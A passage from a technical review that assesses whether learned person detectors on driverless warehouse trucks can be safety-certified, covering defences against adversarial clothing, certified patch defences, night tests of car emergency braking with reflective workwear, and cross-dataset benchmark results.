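| Version of Faster R-CNN | AP without attack | AP, cardboard-type patch | AP, AdvTexture | AP, AdvCaT camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| Spectral defence with adversarial training | 96.1% | 88.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

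These are large improvements, but every attack still lowers the AP, and the protection varies with the type of detector. With PBCAT, DN-DETR, which has a different architecture, reached an AP of only 16.8 per cent against AdvTexture. With the spectral defence and adversarial training, YOLOv8 reached only 64.7 per cent even without an attack.

The two parts of the spectral defence are meant to complement each other. The software blurs patterns with strong contrasts, and a pattern with contrasts weak enough to escape blurring should resemble the faint changes that adversarial training covers. Zhang and colleagues support this with a proof that faint pixel changes always produce weak contrasts. But the argument holds only if weak contrasts always come from faint pixel changes, and they don't. Repainting a large area in one colour can change every pixel in it greatly without creating any contrast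 inside it.

Zhang and colleagues tried to exploit the threshold with three adaptive attacks. One computed the pattern directly through the blurring step, another penalised contrasts, and the third restricted the pattern to a narrow range of brightness. With adversarial training, the detector kept an AP of 88 per cent against the most successful of these attacks using small patches. In the table, this defence does worst against AdvCaT, whose camouflage consists of areas of only a few colours. This is consistent with the gap in the proof but does not show that the gap caused the failures.

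There is much less evidence from filmed tests. Li and colleagues ran PBCAT on four existing videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing, and report that it detected the people in "most frames", without giving a rate. They argue that digital tests are sufficient because printing weakens an attack, but a defence can also weaken on film. Jedi had the highest AP of the nine defences in the digital test of the clothes designed for three versions, but came fifth on film.

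Zhang and colleagues tested the spectral defence on 192 video frames of each type of clothing and measured an AP of 100 per cent on both. But the designers of those clothes had computed the patterns against an undefended detector, and adversarial training alone scored 99 and 100 per cent. Neither study reports a test with clothes printed to defeat its new defence. Even if the 192 frames were independent, finding the person in every one would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the miss rate was below about 1.6 per cent. Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University co-wrote the papers on both defences, on AdvTexture and AdvCaT, and on the test of nine defences. Both defence teams therefore knew the attacks well, but an independent team might find others.

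Neither method needs a prohibitive amount of computation. Training PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for ordinary adversarial training, and it adds no step when the detector is in use. The spectral defence increased the processing time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds on one graphics card. A truck moving at 2 metres per second would travel about 7 centimetres in the extra time, though the delay would be longer on a slower computer.

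A small loss of accuracy on people in ordinary clothing could matter more than a large gain on people in adversarial clothing. Suppose a defence lowers the miss rate for people in adversarial clothing by 50 percentage points but raises it for everyone else by half a point. It would prevent more misses than it causes only if more than about one person in a hundred wore adversarial clothing. The share is presumably far lower in most warehouses, so a manufacturer would have to show that the defence does not make the detector worse for ordinary workers.

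### Mathematical proofs against patches

Some researchers call their defences "certified", meaning that they come with a mathematical proof about one network, one image and a defined set of changes to its pixels. This proof is called a robustness certificate. A safety certificate, by contrast, records an assessor's conclusion that a product meets a standard. For a person detector, that conclusion would have to cover the equipment's faults and operating conditions as well as its ordinary errors. An assessor might accept robustness certificates as evidence, but they do not show how often a truck will fail to stop.

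PatchCleanser, an early example, protects networks that assign one label to a whole image. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The software uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one completely covers any patch of a given size. Suppose the network labels a clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. If someone then adds a patch, the network still gives the correct label when one mask covers the patch, whatever second mask the software adds. A mask that leaves the patch visible may produce a wrong label, but adding the covering mask restores the correct one. The software accepts a label only if it stays the same under every second mask, so the accepted label must be correct.

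Detecting people is harder because a picture may contain several of them in different places. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture and blanks out first one side of each line and then the other, producing 120 partial pictures. Some of these normally contain none of the patch, and an ordinary detector may recognise the visible part of the person there. *ObjectSeeker* then merges the boxes from all the pictures by a rule that prevents false boxes from removing every useful one.

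When the proof succeeds for a person in a test photograph, no single patch of the stated size can stop ObjectSeeker from reporting a person box that covers at least part of them, though possibly only a sliver. The guarantee holds for every patch pattern, even if the attacker knows the defence completely. Its great advantage over the other defences is that it does not depend on how well anyone has searched for an attack.

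The main tests assumed one square patch covering 1 per cent of the image, or 64 by 64 pixels in a 640 by 640 image. When the patch could lie on the object, the proof succeeded for 12 to 27 per cent of objects, depending on the detector, the image collection and whether the label also had to be correct. For the other objects, an attack may or may not exist. The figures cover all kinds of objects, not just people, and many were smaller than the patch. A worker close to a truck would appear larger, so the share for such workers could be higher. With two patches of half the size, the proof succeeded for only 5 per cent of objects in a smaller test.

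Clothing that covers the body falls outside this guarantee. If a nearby worker's box measures 130 by 400 pixels, it takes up about 13 per cent of the same picture, and the worker's shirt and trousers could easily cover several times the area of the patch in the main tests. A line that separates the clothing from the rest of the picture might leave only the worker's head visible. Xiang and colleagues exclude patches that cover an entire object because even a human could not detect an invisible object. In their proof, a patch can contain any pixels, including an exact picture of the background. But real clothing still shows the outline and movement of a body, so a human can easily find a wearer who counts as hidden in the proof.

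ObjectSeeker also needs a lot of computation, because the detector must examine 121 pictures instead of one. Xiang and colleagues reduced the delay to 40 milliseconds with eight graphics processors and other optimisations. In the later comparison by Zheng and colleagues, YOLOv3 under an attack with one patch reached an AP of 69 per cent with ObjectSeeker and 87 per cent with the best defence without a proof.

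More recent proofs have mainly concerned networks that label images without locating anything. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) covers networks that assign several labels to one image, which might establish that a person is present but not where. Earlier masking methods could not certify an image that already contained a successful patch, which is what a camera in use would receive. *MRCert* did so for 35.1 per cent of images in a test with patches 16 pixels wide, again for whole-image labels.

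A truck may not need the correct answer, however, because it could stop whenever it detected an attack. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) develops proofs that attacks on image labels will be detected. DetectorGuard, the predecessor of ObjectSeeker, applies the idea to object detection. DetectorGuard's proof succeeded for only 2 to 12 per cent of objects when the patch could lie on the object. It also raised false alarms on 1.4 to 5.2 per cent of harmless images, which at ten images a second would mean 8 to 31 false alarms a minute.

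## Track tests and crash data: production braking systems and reflective clothing

The experiments described so far used patterns computed to hide a person. Ordinary clothes, even those worn to be seen, can also hide a person from detection systems in finished products. The best evidence comes from cars with pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB), which uses cameras, radar or both to detect a person in the car's path, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not react. The driver remains responsible for avoiding the person, but AEB does much the same job as a person detector on a driverless truck, and researchers can test it in cars that anyone can buy.

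### Crash rates by day and by night

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents crashes. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (Cicchino, 2022), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, compared cars with and without the system, using models on which it was an optional extra. It compared their rates of pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year. It also compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system cannot influence, which helps to separate the effect of the system from that of more careful drivers.

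Cicchino's data covered nearly 1,500 crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022). Cars with pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes and 30 per cent fewer that caused injury. For nearly 650 of the crashes, she also knew the lighting, the speed limit and whether the car was turning. AEB reduced the odds of a crash by 32 per cent in daylight and by 33 per cent under artificial light at dawn, dusk or night. It made no difference at night on unlit roads, when the car was turning, or where the speed limit was 50 miles per hour (80 km/h) or more. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, IIHS noted in *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022).

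The result for unlit roads comes from only part of those 650 crashes, so the analysis could have missed a modest benefit. The 27 per cent measures the reduction in crashes, not the detection rate, since a car may detect someone and still brake too late. Preventing about a quarter of crashes is a good result for a system that backs up a driver, but on a machine without a driver the other three-quarters would still happen.

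Automatic braking for pedestrians works better at night in newer cars. When the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four models at night in 2019, none of them warned or braked in any of 16 runs, which agrees with the crash data from that period. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that in August 2022 only four of the first 23 vehicles in a new night test earned the top rating, and more than half earned a basic score or no credit. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports that when AAA repeated its test with 2024 and 2025 versions of its four models, they avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs.

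### Reflective strips on a test track

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) tested whether reflective clothing makes a person easier for cars to detect at night. The tests, run at IIHS, used three 2023 cars: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car approached a pedestrian crossing at 40 km/h while an adult dummy crossed from the near or far side. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a highly reflective running jacket, or black clothes with 3-centimetre-wide reflective strips on the limbs and major joints. Strips in these places help drivers quickly recognise the moving pattern as a person walking. The crossing was either unlit or had street lighting at 10 lux or at the 20 lux that American federal guidance recommends for crossings.

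The cars hit the dummy in 59 per cent of 167 runs. The Honda hit it in 84 per cent of its runs, the Mazda in 88 per cent and the Subaru in 2 per cent, so the average does not represent any one car. The next table gives the average reduction in speed before impact for the Honda and the Mazda with dipped headlights, published in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A reduction of 100 per cent would mean the car always stopped in time.

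| Car | Street lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for the reflective strips. On the unlit crossing the Honda did not slow for any outfit, so its failure there does not show whether clothing mattered. But at 10 lux it almost stopped for white clothes and did not react to the jacket or the strips, a difference that darkness cannot explain.

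Kidd and Spivey stopped testing a condition once a car had twice in a row failed to react or almost stopped. Most figures in the table therefore come from about four runs, so the difference between 33 and 38 per cent is not meaningful. The zeros for the strips are more convincing because they recur in both cars, at all three lighting levels and in both walking directions.

The table also shows no consistent order of difficulty among outfits or light levels. For the Mazda, the jacket was the easiest outfit on the unlit crossing, while black was the easiest under 20 lux. The Honda slowed more for white clothes under 10 lux than under 20. This makes a learned detector harder to certify, because tests of conventional sensors rely on knowing the hardest case. The maker of a laser scanner can test a very dark object and infer that the scanner will also detect most lighter ones. With these cars,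 success with a person in black does not imply success with a person in reflective clothing, so an assessor would have to test each combination of clothing and light separately.

The Subaru stopped in time in 52 of its 53 runs. It failed once, with the reflective strips under 10 lux. IIHS states that the car slowed by more than 80 per cent in that run, but 82 per cent is also its average for all runs with that outfit and lighting. There were probably five such runs, since the Subaru made 53 runs in 26 conditions, with at least two in each. If it stopped completely in the other four, it slowed by only about 10 per cent in the failed run. That would also explain its overall average of 98 per cent, which would have been above 99 if it had nearly stopped in the failed run. The best car in the test thus seems to have almost completely missed the dummy once, in the outfit that the other two cars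 always missed.

### Real workwear

Kidd and Spivey put their strips on black clothes, but road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow. AAA therefore dressed its dummy in a shirt and trousers that meet Class 3 of the American standard for high-visibility clothing, which combines fluorescent fabric with reflective material. The dummy was the size of an average man and moved its limbs as it crossed at walking pace on a low robotic platform. Each car approached at 40 km/h, five times per condition. The night runs used dipped headlights and no street lighting. The table shows how many runs ended with the car avoiding the dummy.

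| Car | Day, standard clothes | Day, workwear | Night, standard clothes | Night, workwear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

With workwear at night, the Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five runs, and it hit the dummy at about 40 km/h every time. With standard clothes, it had warned the driver in three of five runs. The bottom row still shows a slight overall improvement with workwear because the Malibu and the Tesla did better. A manufacturer who reports one detection rate for a whole range of clothes, or for several versions of a product, could hide a complete failure in the same way.

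However, five runs are very few. If workwear made no difference and the Accord would have given three warnings in ten night runs whatever the dummy wore, the chance that all three would fall among the five runs with standard clothes would be 1 in 12. For the two avoided collisions, the chance would be 2 in 9. The Malibu's improvement from one to three is weaker evidence, since a result at least that favourable to workwear would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Even if the Accord really is worse with workwear, its five failures in a row are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with its reacting in up to 45 per cent of such encounters. Likewise, the Camry's five successes with workwear at night are compatible with a collision in up to 45 per cent of encounters.

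A count of avoided collisions also doesn't show how narrowly some cars avoided them. With workwear in daylight, the Camry stopped at least 1.5 metres from the dummy, while the Tesla avoided it four times by only 4 to 10 centimetres. The test driver released the accelerator after each warning, which was enough to slow the Tesla through its electric motor. In daylight with standard clothes, the Tesla warned the driver every time but never braked automatically. It missed the dummy by 14 to 22 centimetres in three runs and hit it at about 26 km/h in the other two. A driverless truck would have nobody to react to the warning, so those three misses should not count in favour of automatic detection.

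Two other tests support AAA's result for the Accord, which would be weak evidence by itself, particularly as it was one outlier among only four cars. Kidd and Spivey had already found that another Honda failed to respond to reflective clothing, and the German automobile club ADAC has since found similar failures in other makes. ADAC tested six cars in the dark in 2026: a Mercedes CLA, a Tesla Model Y, a BYD Seal, a Hyundai Tucson, a Dacia Duster and an Opel Astra. *ADAC-Studie* (Hesse, 2026) reports that all six avoided an adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest, but almost all reacted too late or not at all when the dummy wore standard reflective workwear. ADAC called this a dangerous safety gap in the title of its press release, *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026).

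In the tests with a child dummy, all six cars detected the child in dark clothes, so they could detect a small person at night. When the child wore reflective clothes and a school bag, nearly all failed, and only the Mercedes detected such a child running out from behind a parked car. The bag also changes the child's outline, which makes it harder to attribute the failures to the clothes alone. ADAC set a separate reference speed for each car, so the results are better suited to comparing outfits than to ranking the cars.

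### Possible causes

Nobody outside the manufacturers knows why these cars failed. Kidd and Spivey suggest that reflective strips on black clothes may look like separate pieces instead of one human form. Reflective material sends light back towards its source, so in headlights the strips shine while the rest of the body stays dark. That would fit AAA's finding that the Accord failed with workwear only at night. It doesn't explain why the Honda in the other test also didn't respond to a fully reflective jacket. ADAC suspects the software that classifies road users more than the sensors, and Hesse writes that updates might therefore solve many of the problems. After an update, a manufacturer would have to repeat its earlier tests, because retraining a network can also change its output for people it used to detect.

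All three tests measured whether the car stopped, but a car can fail to stop even when its detector has found the person. The software may wait for more images or for confirmation from a radar, or it may set a high threshold for braking, since needless hard stops in traffic can cause rear-end collisions. A slow warehouse truck could use a lower threshold, which might avoid some of these failures. Carmakers do not publish their detection software, so attributing the failures to a neural network is only a plausible inference.

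The dummies are another reason for caution. A detector might find a real worker in the same clothes more easily because of the worker's face or natural gait. But dummies may also make cars look better than they are. In the standard IIHS test they wear black shirts and blue trousers, and Kidd and Spivey warn that such fixed requirements may encourage manufacturers to tune their software too narrowly. The Honda CR-V failed to slow for any reflective outfit, although it had earned "advanced", the second-highest rating, in the IIHS night test. When ADAC carried out its study, the prescribed test scenarios did not include detecting reflective workwear.

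Speed and light also differ between a road and a warehouse. At night, the Accord braked for the dummy in standard clothes in three runs, starting between 6 and 10 metres away. By day, it started more than 11 metres away. From 40 km/h, braking at 6 metres was too late to avoid a collision. The truck in the earlier example, moving at 2 metres per second, needs only 3 metres to stop, so it would have stopped in time. Low speed makes up for late detection, but it doesn't help when the detector never reports the person, as seems to have happened with workwear. Most warehouse aisles are brighter than a road at night, and workwear did no harm in AAA's daytime runs. A truck driving with its lamps on through a dark yard or an unlit storage area would be in conditions much closer to those of the night tests.

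None of these systems had a performance level, and no carmaker had promised that they would detect everyone. AAA advises drivers not to rely on them alone. The failures therefore don't contradict any safety certificate. But they are more relevant to certification than the computed patterns, because many warehouse employers require high-visibility workwear, and a detector that works less well on people wearing it would fail most often on those it is supposed to protect.

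### The cars that stopped

The Subaru, the Camry and, with the child dummy, the Mercedes show that reflective clothing does not defeat every production system. The Subaru's success is hard to attribute to extra sensors. Two of the three cars in Kidd and Spivey's test had radar as well as cameras, and the Subaru was probably the one without radar, since the 2019 Forester in an earlier IIHS test used only cameras. So an argument against certification cannot rest on the claim that cameras inevitably miss people in workwear. A manufacturer could reply that the Honda and the Mazda were poor products and that its own detector, with suitable training and tests, is one of the good ones.

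An assessor would have to take that reply seriously, but would need evidence about the specific product. Results for one car are weak evidence about another, even when both are new, use cameras and pass the same official tests. There are also far too few successful runs to support a safety function. Even if the runs were a fair sample of real encounters, one failure in 53 is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9 per cent. The figure in the stereo-camera specification is about three misses in ten million. To show by such runs alone that a detector meets it, a manufacturer would need roughly ten million runs without a failure.

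## Benchmarks that train on one dataset and test on another

Ten million faultless runs on one test track would not show how well a detector works elsewhere. A manufacturer trains a detector once and sells it to customers whose buildings may not appear in the training data. Researchers imitate this with cross-dataset evaluation. They train a detector on dataset A, test it on held-out pictures from A, and then test it, without retraining, on dataset B, which other people collected elsewhere.

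Many developers test only on held-out pictures from A. Suppose a manufacturer records 100,000 pictures in its own warehouse and sets aside a random tenth for testing. The test pictures then show the same racks, lamps and workers as the training pictures, and were often taken within a fraction of a second of them. A network that relies partly on this familiar background will still score well. In dataset B the camera, surroundings, people and light may all differ at once, as they may at a customer's site. A cross-dataset test may be harsher than a real installation in one respect, because a manufacturer can mount the same camera at the same height on every truck.

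Dataset B may also contain easier or harder pictures than A, which would change the miss rate even for a detector that worked equally well in unfamiliar places. Researchers therefore train a second copy of the detector on B and test both copies on the same pictures from B. The difference between their miss rates shows how much training on A instead of B raises the miss rate.

### Specialised detectors on unfamiliar streets

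In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2021), Hasan, Liao and colleagues applied this test to pedestrian detectors designed for use in cars. They extended the work in *Pedestrian Detection* (2022). One of the datasets they used, Caltech, comes from ten hours of driving in Los Angeles, and another, CityPersons, shows streets in and near Germany. The main results cover people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 per cent visible. The miss rate is an average over thresholds that allow between one false alarm per hundred pictures and one per picture.

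| Detector | Trained and tested on Caltech | Trained on CityPersons, tested on Caltech | Trained and tested on CityPersons | Trained on Caltech, tested on CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet, specialised | 4.1% | 10.2% | 8.8% | 41.4% |
| CSP, specialised | 5.0% | 12.1% | 11.0% | 43.7% |
| ALFNet, specialised | 6.1% | 17.8% | 12.0% | 47.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, general | 9.7% | 11.8% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
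| Cascade R-CNN, general | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

Cascade R-CNN, a general object detector, missed 6.2 per cent of people when trained and tested on Caltech. The same trained network missed 36.5 per cent when tested on CityPersons. A copy trained on CityPersons missed 11.2 per cent on that dataset, so about 5 points of the increase come from harder pictures and about 25 from unfamiliar ones. Hasan and colleagues blame the lack of variety in the Caltech data, whose roughly 43,000 pictures show only 1,273 different people.

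In the other direction, a Cascade R-CNN trained on CityPersons had a miss rate of 11.2 per cent on CityPersons and 8.8 per cent on Caltech. The rate fell because Caltech is easier, and a copy trained on Caltech had a miss rate of only 6.2 per cent there. A manufacturer that published only the first two figures could give the impression that its product works better in new places.

The specialised pedestrian detectors lost more accuracy than the general ones when tested on a different dataset. BGCNet had the lowest miss rate of the five detectors when trained and tested on Caltech, but Cascade R-CNN did better there when both were trained on CityPersons, even though both use the same type of network to extract features. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to design choices that suit one dataset, such as preset box sizes and proportions. They also found that such adaptations reduced an older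 Faster R-CNN's miss rate on CityPersons from 24.1 to 15.4 per cent, but raised it from 17.6 to 21.1 per cent when the detector was trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech. The adaptations did help a detector trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons, so specialisation does not always make transfer worse.

Rankings of detectors can also change outside pedestrian detection. *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for finding landmines in pictures from drones and ground vehicles, reports that detectors ranked differently at familiar and new sites, and that larger networks did not consistently lose less accuracy than smaller ones. The detector that scores best on its own dataset may therefore not be the best one for another site.

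### Broader training data

Much of the loss disappears when the training data are varied enough. Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN on Wider Pedestrian, which has 90,000 pictures from street views and surveillance cameras. It missed 3.2 per cent of people on Caltech, about half as many as the copy trained on Caltech. On CityPersons it missed 16.0 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent for the copy trained on that dataset.

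They then continued its training on EuroCity Persons, which covers 31 European cities and closely resembles CityPersons. This reduced the miss rate on CityPersons to 9.7 per cent, although the network had not yet been trained on any pictures from that dataset. Broad pretraining followed by training on similar scenes thus beat training on CityPersons alone. A final round of training on CityPersons lowered the miss rate to 7.5 per cent, removing nearly a quarter of the remaining misses.

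More pictures do not help much if they keep showing the same things. *BMD-45* (2026), a study of traffic cameras, used an older dataset with 1.21 million boxes around only 8,200 different vehicles. A recent transformer detector trained on that dataset scored an average precision (AP) of 0.336 on the study's new cameras. The same model scored 0.838 when trained on pictures from those cameras. *Descriptor* (2026) also found that detectors trained on LLVIP performed poorly on other datasets, although LLVIP was by far the larger dataset in most of the paper's comparisons. A manufacturer's claim to have trained on millions of pictures is therefore not very informative unless the manufacturer also states how many sites, people and cameras they cover.

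### Current detectors

The pedestrian detectors in the table are now several years old, but newer architectures do not solve the problem by themselves. Hasan and colleagues replaced the feature extractor in Cascade R-CNN with a transformer, which did better than the older network when trained on one street dataset and tested on a similar one. But after training on CrowdHuman, a set of crowd pictures from the web, the transformer version missed 10.1 per cent of people on Caltech, compared with 3.4 per cent for the older network. They suspect that developers had not yet tuned transformers as thoroughly as older networks, so this result may no longer hold.

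A newer detector can still lose most of its accuracy on unfamiliar pictures if its training is narrow. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), a YOLOv7 detector trained only on KITTI, a driving dataset, had a pedestrian AP of 11.1 per cent on another, BDD100K. That was 56.2 percentage points below the score without a change of dataset. The network started from random weights to keep the comparison clean, whereas commercial developers normally start from a pretrained network, so the result doesn't show how a good product would perform.

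Part of such a loss may come from changing the camera as well as the place. LOAF, a dataset of images from wide-angle cameras pointed straight down, lets researchers change the scene while keeping the overhead view and type of lens the same. A manufacturer could arrange roughly the same conditions for its own product. *Large-Scale Person Detection and Localization using Overhead Fisheye Cameras* (2023) describes a training set of 7 indoor and 28 outdoor scenes, and researchers can evaluate a detector separately on these scenes and on new ones. Wakai, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Panoramic Distortion-Aware Tokenization for Person Detection and Localization in Overhead Fisheye Images*, used LOAF to test a transformer detector developed partly at Panasonic. Its AP for locating people far from the camera was 32 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method. This result shows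 how much a design suited to one view can achieve, but it does not measure how much accuracy the detector keeps in a new place.

Open-vocabulary models are pretrained even more broadly, on huge collections of pictures and text. They look for whatever a written prompt describes, so a user can ask for a "person" without training the model on local pictures. In *IndoorCrowd*, Nae, Moldoveanu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models in four places on a university campus. Annotators marked every person in 620 pictures by hand, without first seeing the models' output.

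| Place | People per picture | Average size of a person's box | SAM 3, recall | SAM 3, precision | Grounded SAM, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy atrium | 12.2 | 61 pixels | 88% | 52% | 47% |
| Corridor | 5.4 | 136 pixels | 98% | 75% | 94% |
| Entrance hall | 8.0 | 91 pixels | 95% | 83% | 82% |
| Quieter atrium, from high above | 6.9 | 59 pixels | 98% | 65% | 94% |

SAM 3 found 98 per cent of people in two places without any local training, which few detectors could have done in 2021. In the busy atrium, it missed 12 per cent and reported 3,596 people where the annotators had marked 2,128. A truck that stopped for every report would often stop unnecessarily. Grounded SAM produced fewer false detections but missed more than half of the people in the same atrium. Grounded SAM's recall across all four places combined is about 71 per cent, which is a misleading estimate of its recall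 in any one of them.

Nae and colleagues also trained conventional detectors on their pictures. The best, a transformer called RT-DETR-L, missed about 17 per cent of people. The test scenes may not have been new to the detector, because the paper describes the split once as two scenes for training and two for testing, and once as all four scenes in both sets.

An open-vocabulary model can also do worse on people than a smaller detector trained for the purpose. In *Beyond Boundaries* (2025), the open-vocabulary model Grounding DINO reached an AP for people of 33.4 per cent on street pictures with artificial fog, while a conventional detector trained on the same streets in clear weather reached 38.9 per cent. The average over eight kinds of object does not show this weakness, because Grounding DINO led by 34.3 to 29.6 per cent.

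### Moving learned detectors into industrial buildings

Industrial comparisons are scarce and mostly concern lidar. Networks that detect people in lidar point clouds have the same difficulty with unfamiliar data as those that use camera images. In the Bosch study *Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics*, Linder, Vaskevicius and colleagues (2021) tested lidar networks in a food factory's warehouse. Those trained on driving data sometimes did significantly worse than simpler detectors that use a flat laser scan near the floor, although the lidar recorded far more vertical detail. The researchers thought the most likely reasons were the different sensor resolution and mounting height, and the indoor surroundings.

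To fix this, they retrained the networks on about 27,000 frames from the same warehouse, labeled automatically by a camera-based detector. This saves weeks of manual work, but people the camera-based detector misses get no label, so the lidar network may learn to miss them too. The test covered only two scenes, totaling three minutes, in the same warehouse, so it measured adaptation to that warehouse and not transfer to another.

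The view from an overhead crane differs even more from the view from a car. For *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR*, Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala (2026) mounted a lidar 2.94 metres above the floor of an industrial workspace. They first ran networks trained on driving data, exactly as the developers had released them. Of the four that could recognise people, two, PointPillars and PV-RCNN, did not find anyone. The table shows the recall of the other two before and after retraining.

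| Horizontal distance from the lidar | SECOND, before | SECOND, after | VoxelNeXt, before | VoxelNeXt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 metre | 29% | 83% | 48% | 97% |
| up to 3 metres | 57% | 88% | 52% | 87% |
| up to 5 metres | 52% | 85% | 43% | 73% |

Before retraining, SECOND performed worst on people almost directly below the sensor, who are closest to it and in the greatest danger from a falling load. A car's lidar scans standing people from the side, never from above, so the viewpoint is a likely cause.

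Retraining used only 29 frames showing three people, and the test used 76 frames showing ten other people. SECOND's misses fell from 48 to 15 per cent, which is encouraging for anyone who can collect data at each site. But PV-RCNN still found only 24 per cent of people within 5 metres after retraining. The retraining and test frames came from the same room, so the test does not show how well the retrained networks would work under another crane.

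If local retraining is the remedy, every customer gets a slightly different network, and an assessor who had approved the original would have to decide whether that approval covers the retrained versions. None of these studies trained a person detector in one factory or warehouse and tested it in several others, although that experiment would come closest to providing what a truck manufacturer needs to know.

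### Real and apparent causes of the gap

The crane results suggest that viewpoint affects detection, and aerial images show a similar effect. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026), the best model found only 24.7 per cent of the objects, which were of many kinds. Objects in aerial images are also small, and small people are generally harder to detect because they cover fewer pixels.

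Size cannot be the whole explanation. In the two atria that Nae and colleagues filmed, people had almost the same average size and overlapped one another about equally often, yet Grounded SAM found 94 per cent of them in one atrium and only 47 per cent in the busier one. The busier atrium had nearly twice as many people per picture, a larger share of very small ones, and furniture that hid parts of them, which the measure of overlap did not count. A manufacturer that specified only a minimum size in pixels would have treated the two places as equivalent.

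Some of the gap may come from the scoring alone. Annotators of different datasets follow different rules, and a detector learns the rules of its training data as well as what people look like. In Caltech and CityPersons, every box has the same proportions, however the person stands. Suppose such a box is 200 pixels high and 80 wide, and a detector trained on another dataset draws a tight box around a person seen from the side, equally high but only 38 pixels wide. The IoU is 0.475, just below the usual limit of 0.5, so the benchmark records both a missed person and a false alarm, even though the detector found the person and the truck would have stopped.

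This may have exaggerated the weakness of specialised detectors. CSP missed 19.4 per cent of people on EuroCity Persons even after Hasan and colleagues had trained it on that dataset, while Cascade R-CNN missed 6.9 per cent. CSP's design relies on boxes of fixed proportions, which EuroCity Persons does not use, so CSP may have found many of the people it was counted as missing but drawn the wrong box. Other parts of its design could also be responsible.

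Datasets also differ in what they label as one object. *BMD-45* left bicycles and motorcycles out of one comparison because its boxes include the rider and the other dataset's boxes usually do not. The Cityscapes street dataset labels people on foot and riders separately. If an open-vocabulary model prompted with "person" also marks cyclists, the benchmark counts those correct detections as false alarms, which may partly explain Grounding DINO's low score for people.

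But differing annotation cannot explain the largest losses. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, trained one type of detector on four datasets in turn and scored it again after matching each predicted label to the most similar one in the new dataset. This raised the AP by only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, far less than most of the losses. The matching corrects for differences in label names but not in box shape. Yet Caltech and CityPersons both use boxes with fixed proportions, and Cascade R-CNN still did 25 points worse when moved from one to the other. In the crane study, a box counted as correct at an IoU of only 0.1, so most of the people recorded as missed really had been missed.

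### What a manufacturer can claim about a new site

A score on held-out pictures shows how a detector performed on those pictures at the tested threshold. A manufacturer cannot use it to claim a miss rate for a building that the pictures do not represent. Good scores on several independent datasets are better evidence, because they make it less likely that the detector depends on one background or camera, but they still do not set an upper limit on the miss rate at a new site. Grounded SAM's miss rate ranged from 6 to 53 per cent even among four places on one campus.

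To claim such a limit, a manufacturer would have to count sites instead of pictures, because even a million pictures from one warehouse only measure how well the detector works there. If the detector met its target at ten sites chosen at random from all those where the manufacturer intends to sell its trucks, the manufacturer could say with 95 per cent confidence that the detector would fall short at no more than 26 per cent of all the sites. Reducing that limit to 5 per cent would take 59 sites without a failure. The manufacturer would also need enough data from each site to show that the detector had met the target there, which is a large task when the target is a very low miss rate.

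The alternative is to test the detector in the customer's own building before the truck goes into service. This avoids having to infer its performance from results in other places, and could reveal a poor viewpoint or a confusing background within days. The result would hold only for the conditions during the test, so a test on a bright June morning would not show how well the detector works on a December night shift.

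## Tests under low light, glare, dust and failing sensors

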